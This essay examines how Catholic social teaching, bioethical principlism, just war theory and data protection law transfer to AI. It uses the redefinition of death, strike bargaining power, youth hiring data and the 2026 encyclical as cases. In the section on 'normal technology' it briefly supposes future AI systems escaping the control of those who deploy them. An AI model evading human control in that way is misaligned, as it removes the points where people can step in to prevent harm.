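# Moral frameworks written for earlier technologies: what carries over to AI and what breaks

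## The four frameworks and what it means to carry one over to AI

A moral framework is a connected set of values, rules and institutions for judging conduct in some field. Much of the language people now use to argue about artificial intelligence comes from four such frameworks. Catholic social teaching is the Church's doctrine on work, property and society. Principlism, the most widely taught method in bioethics, judges medical cases by four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Just war theory sets moral conditions for going to war and for conduct within it. Data protection law limits what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. Its best-known form is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

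Each of the four frameworks took shape around an older problem, and people now apply it to machines that write, diagnose, select targets and learn from billions of documents. Regulators use the GDPR against chatbots, officers debate autonomous weapons under criteria that go back to Augustine, and on 15 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV signed the *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas"* (2026), on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. In some cases the old concept applies without trouble, and in others it needs rewriting or gives no usable answer.

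### What the frameworks were for

Catholic social teaching is usually dated from *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical (a pope's letter to the bishops) that Leo XIII issued in 1891 in response to the problems of factory work. Leo described workers who had lost the protection of the guilds and stood "isolated and helpless" before employers and competition, while a small number of very rich men controlled the hiring of labour. He defended private property against socialists who proposed to abolish it, and set out duties for both workers and employers. Workers had to do the work they had freely agreed to and refrain from violence. Employers could not treat workers as bondsmen, work them beyond their strength or misuse them "as though they were things in the pursuit of gain". According to Catholic Answers' encyclopedia entry *Rerum Novarum* (2019), Leo was applying old doctrines on property and employment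 to modern conditions, so the tradition's founding text itself carried older ideas over to a new setting.

Bioethics developed in response to a research scandal. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service observed untreated syphilis in several hundred Black men in Alabama. Its doctors did not tell the men what they had, and withheld penicillin after it became the standard cure. Congress responded in 1974 by creating a national commission, whose Belmont Report (1979) set out three principles for research on human beings: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Also in 1979, Tom Beauchamp, who had worked for the commission, and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which extended beyond research to medical care and gave principlism its four principles. Both texts were written for situations in which a professional deals with one person, can explain things to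 that person and can hear a refusal.

Just war theory is some fifteen centuries older than the others. Bain (2026), in *Just War Tradition and Ethical Frameworks*, repeats the common suggestion that it grew out of Augustine's efforts to justify participation in Rome's wars. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas required a just war to have a sovereign's authority, a just cause and a right intention. Bain's modern list, taken from the US Defense Department's law of war manual, adds that the means must be proportionate to the cause and peaceful alternatives exhausted. Its principles for conduct within war are discrimination (attacking only legitimate targets), proportionality and responsibility. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their protocols of 1977 turned some of the rules on conduct into treaty law. By then, people had already had to apply the theory to bombers and nuclear arms.

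Data protection came out of a fight over computers. In the mid-1960s the US Social Science Research Council proposed a single National Data Center to make national statistics easier to calculate. Privacy advocates denounced the plan as a grotesque invasion of privacy, and the outcry defeated it, according to History News Network, though the fear of central files remained. In 1973 a US government report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, set out fair information practices. As Matthan (2025) summarises them in *Our data privacy safeguards could also go against us*, organisations must give notice before they collect personal data, seek consent before they process it, take no more than a stated purpose needs and use it only for that purpose. European states passed laws in the same decade because computers seemed to threaten privacy, according to Julien Rossi's doctoral research.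 In 1981 the Council of Europe opened a data protection convention for signature, the first binding international treaty in the field. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, and it has applied since 2018.

Data protection is one of the four frameworks, but calling it "pre-AI" is at best half true. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Why data protection legislation offers a powerful tool for regulating AI* argues that legislators created this body of law in response to automation, computers and the idea of future "thinking machines", so its immediate relevance to large language models is no accident. The first existential legal challenges to these models after their launch came under data protection law. The legal scholar Daniel Solove, in *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy*, agrees that AI is the future long predicted for privacy law, but concludes that it exposes shortcomings these laws had all along.

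So if a data protection rule fails on a language model, "nobody could have seen this coming" is a weak explanation, and one should look harder at how legislators designed the rule and whether regulators applied it. Still, the machines legislators had in mind in the 1970s kept files, and the fair information practices concern records that somebody collects, stores, consults and can correct. Lawmakers may have foreseen thinking machines in general and still written rules for stored records.

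### Values, rules, institutions and what they rest on

To transfer a concept to AI is to apply it so that it still guides decisions and still protects what its authors wanted to protect. A concept can fail at either. Everyone may agree that "AI must serve human dignity" without that settling any dispute about what a company may build. A consent form that staff collect from every patient may guide the staff but protect nobody, if no patient can tell what the form is about.

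Each framework can be separated into three layers, which are a value, a rule and a set of institutions. In informed consent, the value is a person's authority over their own body. The rule is that a doctor must explain a treatment and obtain agreement before starting it. The institutions are the ethics committees that review research, the courts that hear claims and the professional bodies that discipline doctors. People who disagree about whether a framework "works" for AI are often talking about different layers. One may mean that autonomy still matters, while another means that no existing committee is responsible for reviewing a chatbot.

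Rules also depend on background conditions, which are facts about the original setting that a rule relies on, usually without stating them. The consent rule assumes one identifiable patient and a doctor who knows what the treatment is for. The rule that data collected for one purpose may not serve an incompatible one assumes that the collector had a purpose in mind at the time. Leo XIII, unusually, stated such a condition outright when he wrote that "capital cannot do without labor, nor labor without capital". His hope for harmony between the classes depends on that mutual need. Most rule-makers leave such facts unstated because nothing else is possible in their world, so the facts are hard to notice until a machine changes them.

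Mary Hesse's *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963) offers one way to judge what carries over from a familiar thing to an unfamiliar one. Hesse studied how physicists reason by analogy, for instance from billiard balls to the molecules of a gas, and sorted the properties of the familiar thing into three groups. The positive analogy contains the properties known to be shared, such as moving and colliding. The negative analogy contains those known not to be shared, such as colour. The neutral analogy contains those that might or might not be shared, and new predictions come from these. Hesse also required that the causal relations that make the familiar thing behave as it does not belong to the negative analogy, and this matters more than the number of shared properties. Colour plays no part in how billiard balls bounce, so its absence in molecules does not weaken the analogy.

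The same procedure works on rules. Asad Ramzan Ali, in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, compares the computing power behind AI to nineteenth-century rail. When railroads controlled 90 percent of coal transport, American states and Congress regulated their prices. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold roughly two-thirds of the cloud market and are making exclusive agreements that shut out competitors, so Ali proposes the tools that worked on utilities, namely interoperability, non-discrimination rules and, if necessary, breaking up the companies' businesses. The relevant likeness is causal, since the owner of a bottleneck who also competes with its customers has a motive to favour itself, whether the bottleneck is track or data centres. It doesn't matter that cloud companies lay no rails. The proposal does depend on whether computing power will stay as scarce as rail routes were,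 which belongs to the neutral analogy. The comparison supports rules about access to computing power, but not conclusions about what a model may tell a patient.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) distrust the whole exercise of carrying frameworks over to AI. In *The Digital Gorilla*, they describe an "analogy trap" in which policymakers liken AI to products, platforms or infrastructure, and each analogy brings its own regime, so the regimes overlap and often contradict one another. Their deeper objection is that certain advanced systems are no longer mere instruments and act as centres of power in their own right. Ali answers the complaint about overlap by breaking AI into components and looking for a rule for each, but this does not answer the claim about power, which concerns the assembled system. In Hesse's terms, the dispute over power is about whether "somebody else wields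 it" belongs to the positive or the negative analogy.

### A worked repair: the ventilator and the definition of death

Repair means rewriting a rule so that it protects the same value under new conditions. The best-documented case from before AI concerns the moment of death, and it shows how much can go right and wrong.

For most of history, doctors declared people dead when their breathing and heartbeat had stopped. This worked because the brain dies within minutes without blood, and breathing stops without signals from the brain. If the heart or the brain failed, the other soon did too. *Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025) describes how the mechanical ventilator broke this link. By the middle of the twentieth century, hospitals were caring for patients whose hearts still beat but whose brains would never recover.

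The law had no category for such patients. In 1958 the Supreme Court of Arkansas heard a claim that a woman who had lain unconscious for 17 days after a car accident had died at the same instant as her husband, who was found dead at the scene. The judges dismissed it, treating as beyond dispute that "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead". In May 1968 Bruce Tucker, a Black man who had suffered a cerebral haemorrhage after a fall, arrived at the Medical College of Virginia. About twenty hours later a transplant team took out his heart and kidneys without his family's consent, and the family sued. By the Arkansas court's reasoning the surgeons had operated on a living man, but they won in 1972 on the ground that Tucker's brain had already stopped functioning.

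Between those dates a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed a new rule. Beecher, Adams, Barger and colleagues (1968), in *A Definition of Irreversible Coma*, named the lost background condition with rare clarity. From ancient times the brain had died within minutes of the heart's stopping, so the old test was "sufficiently accurate"; with modern resuscitation it no longer held. They set out what a doctor had to find instead:

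- no response to any stimulus, however painful;
- no movement and no breathing, which the doctor may test by switching off the respirator for three minutes;
- no reflexes, with pupils fixed and dilated;
- as confirmation, a flat electroencephalogram, the recording of the brain's electrical activity.

Doctors were to repeat all the tests at least 24 hours later, and to rule out low body temperature and sedative drugs, which can imitate the condition. The committee also wanted the physician in charge to consult colleagues, to declare death before switching off the respirator, and to have no part in any later transplant.

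Of the three layers, the committee meant to leave the value alone, but it replaced the test and adjusted the institution by keeping the transplant surgeon away from the declaration. Beecher later remarked that only "a very bold man" would try to define death itself. The legal scholars Alexander Capron and Leon Kass made a similar separation in 1972, with four levels from general to specific: the basic concept of death, general physiological standards, operational criteria, and particular tests. They argued that legislators should write law at the level of the general standards, because a statute about tests would tie medicine to existing tests and a statute about the concept would provoke a bitter philosophical dispute.

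States largely followed their advice. Kansas had already passed a brain-death law in 1970, whose wording seemed to create two kinds of death, one of them for organ donors. Other states passed laws with different wording, so a patient could be legally dead in one state and alive in the next. The Uniform Determination of Death Act of 1980 resolved most of these problems. It defines death as the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem. Thirty-seven states have adopted it, by Clinton's count. Its drafters chose not to explain how the two standards relate, because an explanation would have lost them support.

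The neurologist James Bernat and two colleagues objected to this economical approach at the time. They argued that a standard of death has to be adequate in every case, not only in most, and proposed a statute that treated all death as death of the brain. Four decades later, the Uniform Law Commission tried to revise the act, found no consensus and in 2023 paused the effort indefinitely. Doctors cannot reliably test every function of the brain, better resuscitation has made "irreversible" hard to apply, and some families reject the concept of brain death in court. More fundamentally, the repaired rule, like the original, relied on a background condition that did not hold. The drafters of 1980 believed that the brain holds the body's functions together, so that biological death follows soon after the brain fails. *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary on Clinton's history, reports that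 this was recognized as wrong during the revision, and that biological life can continue for years after the diagnosis.

It is not clear that the new criterion was a repair. The committee wanted it because hopeless patients were a burden on families, hospitals and people waiting for beds, and because "obsolete criteria" caused controversy in obtaining organs. Neither reason is about protecting the person on the ventilator. Critics noticed this, and by 1971 The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Death Committee Called Callous* was reporting attacks from philosophers and theologians. Around the same time, the German-American philosopher Hans Jonas objected that a doctor may let a hopeless patient die without first pronouncing the patient dead, and that doctors should lean towards life when nobody knows exactly where the border between life and death lies. He had a point that there was an alternative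 to redefining death, but in the late 1960s American doctors had no accepted way to withdraw life support from a living patient. The Quinlan case gave surrogates the right to refuse it in 1976. Had that right come first, the committee's argument about the burden of hopeless patients would have lost much of its force.

The value survived in part. The dead donor rule, under which surgeons may take vital organs only from the dead, still applies, and the doctor who declares death is kept separate from the transplant team, a protection the old test didn't need. But according to *Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies*, anyone who introduces a new definition of death needs a coherent concept first and then criteria that match it, and the committee started with the criteria. A repair can work for decades when people agree only on the rule, but it remains open to challenge as long as those who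 apply it disagree about the rule's purpose.

### Four outcomes

When someone applies an old concept to a new technology, one of four things happens. Concepts from the same framework can have different outcomes, with one carrying over intact and another being lost.

A concept carries over when the existing rule, with no more than ordinary interpretation, still decides cases and protects the same value. The fair information practices have already carried over once. They began as a check on the information government databanks held about citizens. According to a writer for CEPA, a Washington think tank on European affairs, regulators had turned to credit agencies and commercial databases by 1995, and later turned to online advertising. Requiring a stated purpose still made sense when different parties held the data.

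A concept has been repaired when a background condition it relied on has failed and someone has found a new rule that serves the same value, as happened with the definition of death after ventilators came into use.

A concept breaks when the condition has failed and nobody has found a rule that restores the protection. Nuclear weapons are the standard example. Discrimination and proportionality depend on an attacker being able to confine the effects of an attack, and the effects of a thermonuclear strike on a city can hardly be confined. Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) revived the theory for modern readers, concluded that nuclear weapons "explode the theory of just war". The American Catholic bishops tried in 1983 to save part of the theory by tolerating deterrence on strict conditions. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that using nuclear weapons would generally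 violate the law of war, but declined to decide whether a state might use them when its survival was at stake. The judgment that a concept has broken is always provisional, because someone may find a better rule.

Finally, a concept may fit a new technology but go unenforced. In June 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told the House of Commons that international law forbade deliberate attacks on civilian populations. Less than four years later his successor's government directed its bombers at the morale of German civilians, and industrial workers in particular. The aeroplane had made it easier to reach civilians and harder to hit a factory, but the existing rule still clearly covered the bombing of workers' housing, and the government knowingly set it aside.

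Harm can continue either because a rule is not enforced or because it is flawed in concept. One way to tell these apart is to imagine a regulator with ample staff, full access to the system and no political pressure. If that regulator could apply the rule as written and reach a sensible decision, the concept is sound and the problem is enforcement. If the regulator would still not know what to order, the concept is at fault. A related case is political choice, where lawmakers weaken a working rule or add exemptions to it. Companies often have an interest in describing an enforcement problem as a conceptual one, because claiming that a law does not fit AI is a better argument for changing it than admitting they would rather not comply. Regulators can make the opposite mistake and insist on a rule that nobody could carry out.

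### How much has to change

One school holds that existing frameworks and institutions are mostly adequate for governing AI. Its best-known text is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and argue that this requires neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI is minor. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), published a few months later, restates their reasoning that a long causal chain runs from a more capable model to an effect on society, and that harm comes when people deploy the system. Institutions therefore have many points at which to act, and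 many of the limits on AI lie outside the AI, where gains in capability cannot remove them. A reviewer in the law journal Jotwell adds that they oppose what they see as overly aggressive safety laws, such as the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, but not laws on deepfakes or lost jobs.

The slogan "existing frameworks suffice" fits them less well than it did. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called advanced AI transformative and expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They rejected both the idea that superintelligence will sweep institutions away and the treatment of existing organisations, professions and governance as fixed points to which technology must conform. In their view, institutions are a source of stability and need serious reform to keep serving their purpose. Their medical example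 is drug testing, where the clinical trial is a real bottleneck and the next question is how to make testing faster without giving up what trials are for, which amounts to keeping the value and rebuilding the institution.

Bain is closer to the pure position. He argues that just war theory has been applied to countless new weapons and remains the right tool for autonomous ones. But the alternative he considers is a weapon that builds its own ethical framework, and he grants that no such weapon exists. Rejecting that alternative is easy, and doing so shows that the old questions persist but not that the old criteria still answer them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects more bluntly that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeals to readers mainly because they would like it to be true, and that the prospect of superintelligent AI makes new governance urgent. Evidence from earlier technologies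 is inherently limited when it comes to superintelligent AI. If future systems do escape the control of the people who deploy them, there are fewer points in the long causal chain where anyone can step in.

The opposite school holds that a sufficiently new technology needs a new ethics. Its classic author is Jonas, the critic of the Harvard committee. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that all earlier ethics assumed that human nature and the human situation were fixed, and that the effects of an act fell on people near the actor in space and time. He thought these assumptions no longer held because the effects of modern technology are cumulative, often irreversible, and reach the whole planet and future generations, who cannot speak for themselves. Jonas therefore proposed a new imperative to act in ways whose effects are compatible with the continuance of genuine human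 life on earth. He added that, in cases of doubt, a bad prognosis should be given more weight than a good one.

In terms of layers, Jonas argued that the background conditions of ethics itself had failed. The argument is strongest for risks to everyone, where no patient, worker or data subject exists to complain. It is weaker for most disputes about AI so far, in which a company harms particular living people and the questions from the old ethics of the neighbour still apply. His imperative also offers little help with ordinary decisions. A doctor in 1968 could not have used it to decide which patients were dead, and applying his rule of caution to the ventilator might have kept a life-saving machine out of hospitals.

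A third group revises concepts one at a time, expecting neither continuity nor a fresh start. Philosophers of technology, many of them in the Netherlands, have studied how technologies unsettle concepts since about 2020, under the name of conceptual disruption. Jeroen Hopster and Guido Löhr, among others, describe several ways this can happen. A technology may produce a thing for which no concept exists, or one to which two incompatible concepts apply at once, like the patient on the ventilator, who was alive by the heartbeat and dead by the brain. People then have to decide how to classify the case, and the decision is partly moral, because the classification settles what others owe the patient. Ralf Poscher takes a similar approach to law in *Artificial Intelligence and the Right to Data Protection*. He examines what AI does to the traditional understanding of the right, rather than whether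 AI complies with data protection law. He argues that AI creates difficulties for that understanding and outlines an alternative.

Of the three positions, the case-by-case method best describes what happened to the definition of death, but that history also shows a weakness in it. The people with the strongest motive to revise a concept are often those it inconveniences. In 1968 these were hospitals short of beds and surgeons short of organs, and today they are companies that want data or speed. The method has no built-in defence against them. A partial safeguard is to ask whom the old rule protected and whether those people could still object and win under the new one.

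## The dignity of work

Catholic social teaching on work protects people who live by their labour, and their main way to object successfully has been to strike. AI matters to this doctrine chiefly because it can weaken the threat of a strike.

John Paul II (1981) gave the concept its modern statement in *Laborem Exercens*, an encyclical for the ninetieth anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. He separated work in the objective sense, meaning tools, techniques and products, from work in the subjective sense, meaning the person who does it. He argued that the worth of a job comes mainly from the person, so work is "for man" and not man "for work". A surgeon's work may deserve higher pay than a cleaner's, but both are the work of a person, and one should judge any job first by what it does for the worker.

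The just wage is one of two older rules that give the idea practical force. Leo XIII rejected the argument that an employer who pays a freely agreed wage owes nothing more. He argued that labour is personal, because the effort belongs to whoever exerts it, and necessary, because people without property must work to live. If labour were only personal, a worker could fairly accept any wage, or none. Because it is also necessary, a worker who accepts too little out of need is a victim of force, and natural justice requires pay that will support "a frugal and well-behaved wage-earner".

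The other rule is the right to associate. People join together because they are weak alone, and Leo XIII held that a state may not forbid them to do so, since the state grew from the same impulse. He wanted unions to settle disputes, try to arrange a steady supply of work and keep a fund for accidents, sickness and old age. He disliked strikes and hoped laws would remove their causes in advance. John Paul II accepted them more readily. He called the strike legitimate within limits, though an "extreme means", and insisted that workers should not be punished for taking part.

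*Laborem Exercens* also sets out the principle that labour has priority over capital, which contains two claims. The causal claim is that labour is always the primary cause of what an economy produces, while capital is an instrument that earlier labour made. The moral claim is that persons come before things. John Paul II thought the causal claim evident from "the whole of man's historical experience". But the causal claim could stop being true, as any generalisation from history can, while the moral claim cannot fail in that way. As long as every machine needed a worker, nobody had to ask which claim supported the demands of labour.

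### Automation in the 1981 text

John Paul II knew about computers and mentioned microprocessors by name. In his opening pages he listed automation among changes that might influence work as much as the industrial revolution had, and warned that millions of skilled workers might lose their jobs, at least for a time, or have to retrain. In his view technology is normally the worker's ally, because it makes work easier, faster and often better. It becomes "almost his enemy" when it takes away satisfaction, creativity and responsibility, when it takes people's jobs, or when it makes them servants of the machine. He held that the proper subject of work is still the human, even when the machine seems to "work" while a human merely supervises.

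He also described something close to the current worry about graduates. He wrote that educated people could end up in the position of the old industrial proletariat if the number of degree-holders grew while demand for their labour fell. He thought unemployment was especially painful for young people who had trained properly and then found no work.

So the concept already covered lost jobs and degraded jobs. But John Paul II did not consider that machines might change the balance of power between labour and capital. He called both indispensable to production "in any social system", repeating Leo XIII's point that neither can do without the other. The whole doctrine assumes that employers need workers. This need is a reason to pay workers well. Leo XIII argued that states grow rich only through the labour of working people, and that justice "therefore" demands care for their interests. The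 need also gives workers a way to get what they are owed, because an employer who needs them cannot ignore them for long.

Losing this condition would affect the two rules differently. The argument for the just wage rests on the worker's need, which remains even if the employer has little need for the worker. The argument from contribution weakens as machines produce more of the total, and so does the threat to strike.

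### What Leo XIV added in 2026

Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and the Vatican released it on 25 May 2026. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who studies the inner workings of neural networks, took part in the presentation. The encyclical also covers property, subsidiarity, war and lethal decisions by machines. In it, Leo XIV concedes that AI systems are "more 'cultivated' than 'built'" and that even their makers only partly understand them.

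In paragraph 17 he claims that AI challenges the categories of social doctrine "from within", which goes further than saying that old principles apply to something new. *Laborem Exercens* illustrates what such a challenge could look like. In it, John Paul II sorted everything in production into persons, who work, and instruments, which people use. Software that plans and finishes a task overnight, unsupervised, is not a person, but it does much of what he thought only a person could contribute. One can keep the moral claim that people matter more than software, but the claim that labour is always the primary cause of production now needs evidence.

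In paragraphs 148 to 164, Leo XIV makes access to work a test of any economy. John Paul II called the just wage the "key means" of checking whether an economic system is just, although he also held that all unemployment is an evil. The change of emphasis matters because a wage test detects underpaid workers but misses people who have no wage. In paragraph 149, Leo XIV does not regard income support as a full substitute for work. In paragraph 155 he writes that unions and cooperatives are "no longer sufficient by themselves", and in paragraph 156 he proposes criteria for introducing automation.

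*Magnifica Humanitas*, an opinion piece on the Catholic site Catholic Stand, finds the encyclical's chapter on work disappointing because Leo XIV retreats into the familiar language of 1891 and 1981 about the value of work and the dignity of the worker. That is a fair description of the values, which hardly change, but it undervalues paragraph 155. Leo XIII had called unions the most important of all the associations that could help workers. Leo XIV keeps the earlier values but concedes that unions, the institution meant to secure them, are not enough.

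### What a strike costs each side

Arithmetic gives one reason to think he is right. Suppose a strike stops output worth $100,000 a day at a firm where the strikers together earn $40,000 a day. The employer loses the output but saves the wages, so each day costs it $60,000. The workers lose $40,000 a day, so both sides have a reason to settle.

If AI can keep 70 percent of the output running, the strike halts only $30,000 of output a day, while the strikers lose the same $40,000 in wages. The employer still saves those wages, so it is $10,000 a day better off than before the strike. The union can still legally strike, but doing so no longer puts any pressure on the employer.

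If Y is the value of daily output, W the strikers' daily wages and a the share of output that AI can keep going, the employer loses (1 − a)Y − W a day. The loss disappears once a reaches 1 − W/Y, which is 60 percent in the example. Where wages take 70 percent of the value of output, as they might in an office that sells mostly its employees' time, the threshold is only 30 percent. Workers in labour-intensive offices would therefore lose their bargaining power sooner than refinery workers, even if AI were equally good at both jobs. The formula ignores the price of running the AI, savings on materials, and customers who leave because the work gets worse, so real thresholds will differ.

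The example also assumes that a firm able to produce 70 percent of its output without its staff would keep employing all of them, which is unlikely. Suppose it dismisses 70 percent of them and keeps the rest for the work that AI cannot do. If that work is a separate line of products, a strike by the remaining workers halts $30,000 of output, and their position is like the original one on a smaller scale. But if one of them has to check and approve every product, a strike by workers who together earn $12,000 a day stops the entire $100,000 of output. The employer then loses $88,000 a day, far more than before AI arrived.

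AI weakens some workers and strengthens others. Where it does all the work for a unit of output, employers need fewer people and can sit out a strike. Where it does only some of the steps and the others can't be bypassed, the people who perform those remaining steps gain power. The doctrine has a problem in this second case too, because a small, strong group has little self-interest in bargaining for workers who have lost their jobs. John Paul II warned unions against group "egoism", but in his time the workers who could stop production were usually a large part of the workforce.

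### Evidence from payrolls and hiring

The best available data suggest that most employers still need workers, and that the need for beginners is shrinking first. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of American firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in total, each month from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of their work language models could do, based on ratings that other researchers produced with GPT-4, and compares the groups' employment since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

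Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent, and even in the most exposed group it rose by about 4 percent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the three least exposed. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so the study's main figure is that young people's employment in exposed occupations is 19 percent below where it would be had it kept pace with that of their peers in the least exposed groups. The same gap was 15 percent in the July 2025 data. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

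Employers adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people, and much less by dismissing those they had. The number of jobs changed, but base pay hardly did. An inspector who applied only the just wage test to these firms would find nothing new to object to. A union would have no grievance to take up either, because the people who lost out were never hired, so they have no wage to dispute and cannot strike.

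Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they allow for the education that occupations require, part of it began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it persists when they exclude technology firms. It also appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to replace human tasks rather than to complement workers, which explanations based on interest rates or remote work would not predict. I think AI probably accounts for part of the gap, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

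French evidence is similar, with smaller effects on total employment. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published on 8 October 2026, compared occupations by how easily generative AI could perform or assist their tasks. It covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Since the end of 2022, hiring of young people on permanent contracts has fallen more in the more exposed occupations. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28 percent fall in junior hiring for office jobs. But fewer contracts also ended, and firms that reported intensive use of AI did not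 differ significantly from others in total employment.

Statistics Canada reached a more sceptical conclusion in November 2026, which MoneySense reported under the title *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The main reason, according to the news site Head Topics, was that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak market for all young applicants can easily look like an effect of AI when one studies only programmers and call centres. The Canadian finding doesn't explain away the American result, which measures the difference between exposed and unexposed jobs, so a slump common to both would largely cancel out. It does mean that the pattern is not the same in every rich country.

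Genre and Parpais (2026) report a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms, conducted from February to April 2026. Two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI, but only 31 percent of those firms had already seen productivity gains. Firms expected larger gains over the next three years, a moderately negative effect on employment, and no significant fall in their selling prices. If they are right, customers will receive little of the gain, and owners and remaining employees will divide most of it. Leo XIII wrote his rules for that kind of division, and they work only if employees have some power when it happens.

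### A contract that restores the strike

Some unions have begun to bargain over this power. SAG-AFTRA, the American union of actors and other performers, struck against video game companies for almost eleven months from July 2024, largely over AI. In July 2025 its members ratified a new agreement, with about 95 percent in favour. It requires employers to tell performers about a digital replica (a computer-generated copy of their voice or likeness) and get their consent to use it. During a strike, performers may suspend their consent to using the replica to create new material.

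This last clause reduces a from the earlier example, the share of output that AI can keep going, because the replicas must stop when the performers do. Without the clause, a company could answer a strike by having the replicas perform new lines. This is a repair because it protects the old value, bargaining between parties who need each other, by using a contract to restore a dependence that technology had removed.

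The repair depends, however, on the unusual fact that a replica copies one identifiable performer, who can give or refuse consent. A customer service agent whose employer rents a general-purpose model has no similar consent to withhold, since the model learned from the writing of millions of strangers. That agent's union can still negotiate for notice, retraining or a ban on dismissals, but only with whatever bargaining power it has left, and any agreement will protect current employees better than future applicants.

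Criteria for introducing automation, such as those Leo XIV proposes in paragraph 156, apply before the employer installs the system, and someone has to enforce them. Even an ideal regulator, with ample staff and no political pressure, could enforce them only in part. It could order an employer to consult its staff, phase in a system or retrain people. But it would not know which firm to address on behalf of a 23-year-old whom no firm has hired, because no particular employer owes that person a job.

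John Paul II's *Laborem Exercens* distinguishes the direct employer, who signs the contract, from the "indirect employer", which includes every institution that strongly influences the terms of work, above all the state. It gives the indirect employer a duty to act against unemployment, through planning that leaves room for local initiative, and to pay benefits to those without work. The concept extends easily to companies that supply AI, because their products and prices affect how many people their customers hire. But a duty shared by governments, suppliers and international bodies is hard to enforce against any of them.

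It also pushes workers towards politics. John Paul II accepted that unions enter politics in the sense of concern for the common good, but he did not want them too close to parties and warned against strikes for "political" purposes. That restraint did workers little harm when unions could win their demands directly from employers. If employers need workers less, legislation becomes the main way to secure what strikes used to secure, and the restraint does much more harm.

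### Dignity without a job

The most basic objection is that dignity does not depend on having a job. Children, retired people and many people with severe disabilities have no job, and few people would say they are worth less. On this view, if machines can produce what people need, a decent society should share the proceeds and free people from jobs that many of them dislike. Insisting on employment would then mean treating work as a virtue after it had stopped being a necessity.

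This objection is partly mistaken, because in John Paul II's account losing a job takes nothing from a person's worth. He held that people give work its dignity, rather than getting their dignity from it. He applied this to disabled workers, arguing that a community which admitted only the "fully functional" to work would deny its own humanity. He also used "work" more broadly than employment, to mean any manual or intellectual human activity that can be recognised as work, including the daily toil of women at home.

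Leo XIV replies in paragraph 149 that income support can replace a wage but cannot fully replace work. His reasoning is clearer in light of a distinction Leo XIII drew in 1891. Labour is necessary, because people need it to survive, and personal, because they use their own powers in doing it. People who receive enough to live on no longer have to work to survive, but income support does not replace the use of those powers. If John Paul II was right that a person becomes "more a human being" through work, a monthly payment leaves a need unmet.

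This is a good reply to anyone who thinks money is enough, but it doesn't show that people need *paid employment*. Under John Paul II's broad definition, someone who lives on a public income while caring for a parent or restoring a church is working. Leo XIV's position is easier to defend if access to work means access to activity that other people need and recognise, with jobs as the usual way to provide it.

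The stronger reason to doubt income support concerns power. A generous guaranteed income would help workers refuse bad jobs, which its supporters rightly count as a gain in freedom. But people who live on it depend on voters and taxpayers, and they have no labour to withhold if either group changes its mind. It would not make strikes effective again either. With a secure income, the strikers in the example could hold out for a year, but their employer would still be $10,000 better off each day.

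## Common goods and subsidiarity

Workers who can no longer put pressure on an employer may still have a claim on what the machines produce, and a claim to some say in how the owners run them. Catholic social teaching addresses the first claim through the universal destination of goods, a principle about who may benefit from the world's goods, and the second through subsidiarity, which concerns who may decide.

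The Second Vatican Council gave the universal destination of goods its standard wording in 1965, reproduced in EWTN's *Universal Destination of Goods*. The Council taught that God destined the earth and everything in it for all people, so everyone should share created things fairly. Private property is a legitimate way of looking after goods so that they serve everyone. Popes have differed in how strongly they defend it. Leo XIII called private ownership "sacred and inviolable", while Leo XIV writes that Christian tradition never recognised it as "absolute or inviolable". Global Justice Movement (2026), a blog, tries to reconcile them by reading Leo XIII's statement as about natural law and Leo XIV's as about the common good, which it treats as a human construct. Pius XI gave a simpler answer in 1931, that public authority may not abolish the right to own things but may control how owners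 use them.

That answer comes from *Quadragesimo Anno*, the encyclical in which Pius XI (1931) also gave the classic statement of subsidiarity. He called it unjust for a higher body to take over work that "lesser and subordinate organizations" can manage. He said larger bodies should help smaller ones and never "destroy and absorb them". The state should keep the work that only it can do, "directing, watching, urging, restraining". He thought individualism had wiped out guilds and similar associations, leaving nothing between individuals and an overburdened state. He also reported fears that the new official syndicates, meaning those of Mussolini's Italy, let the state replace free activity.

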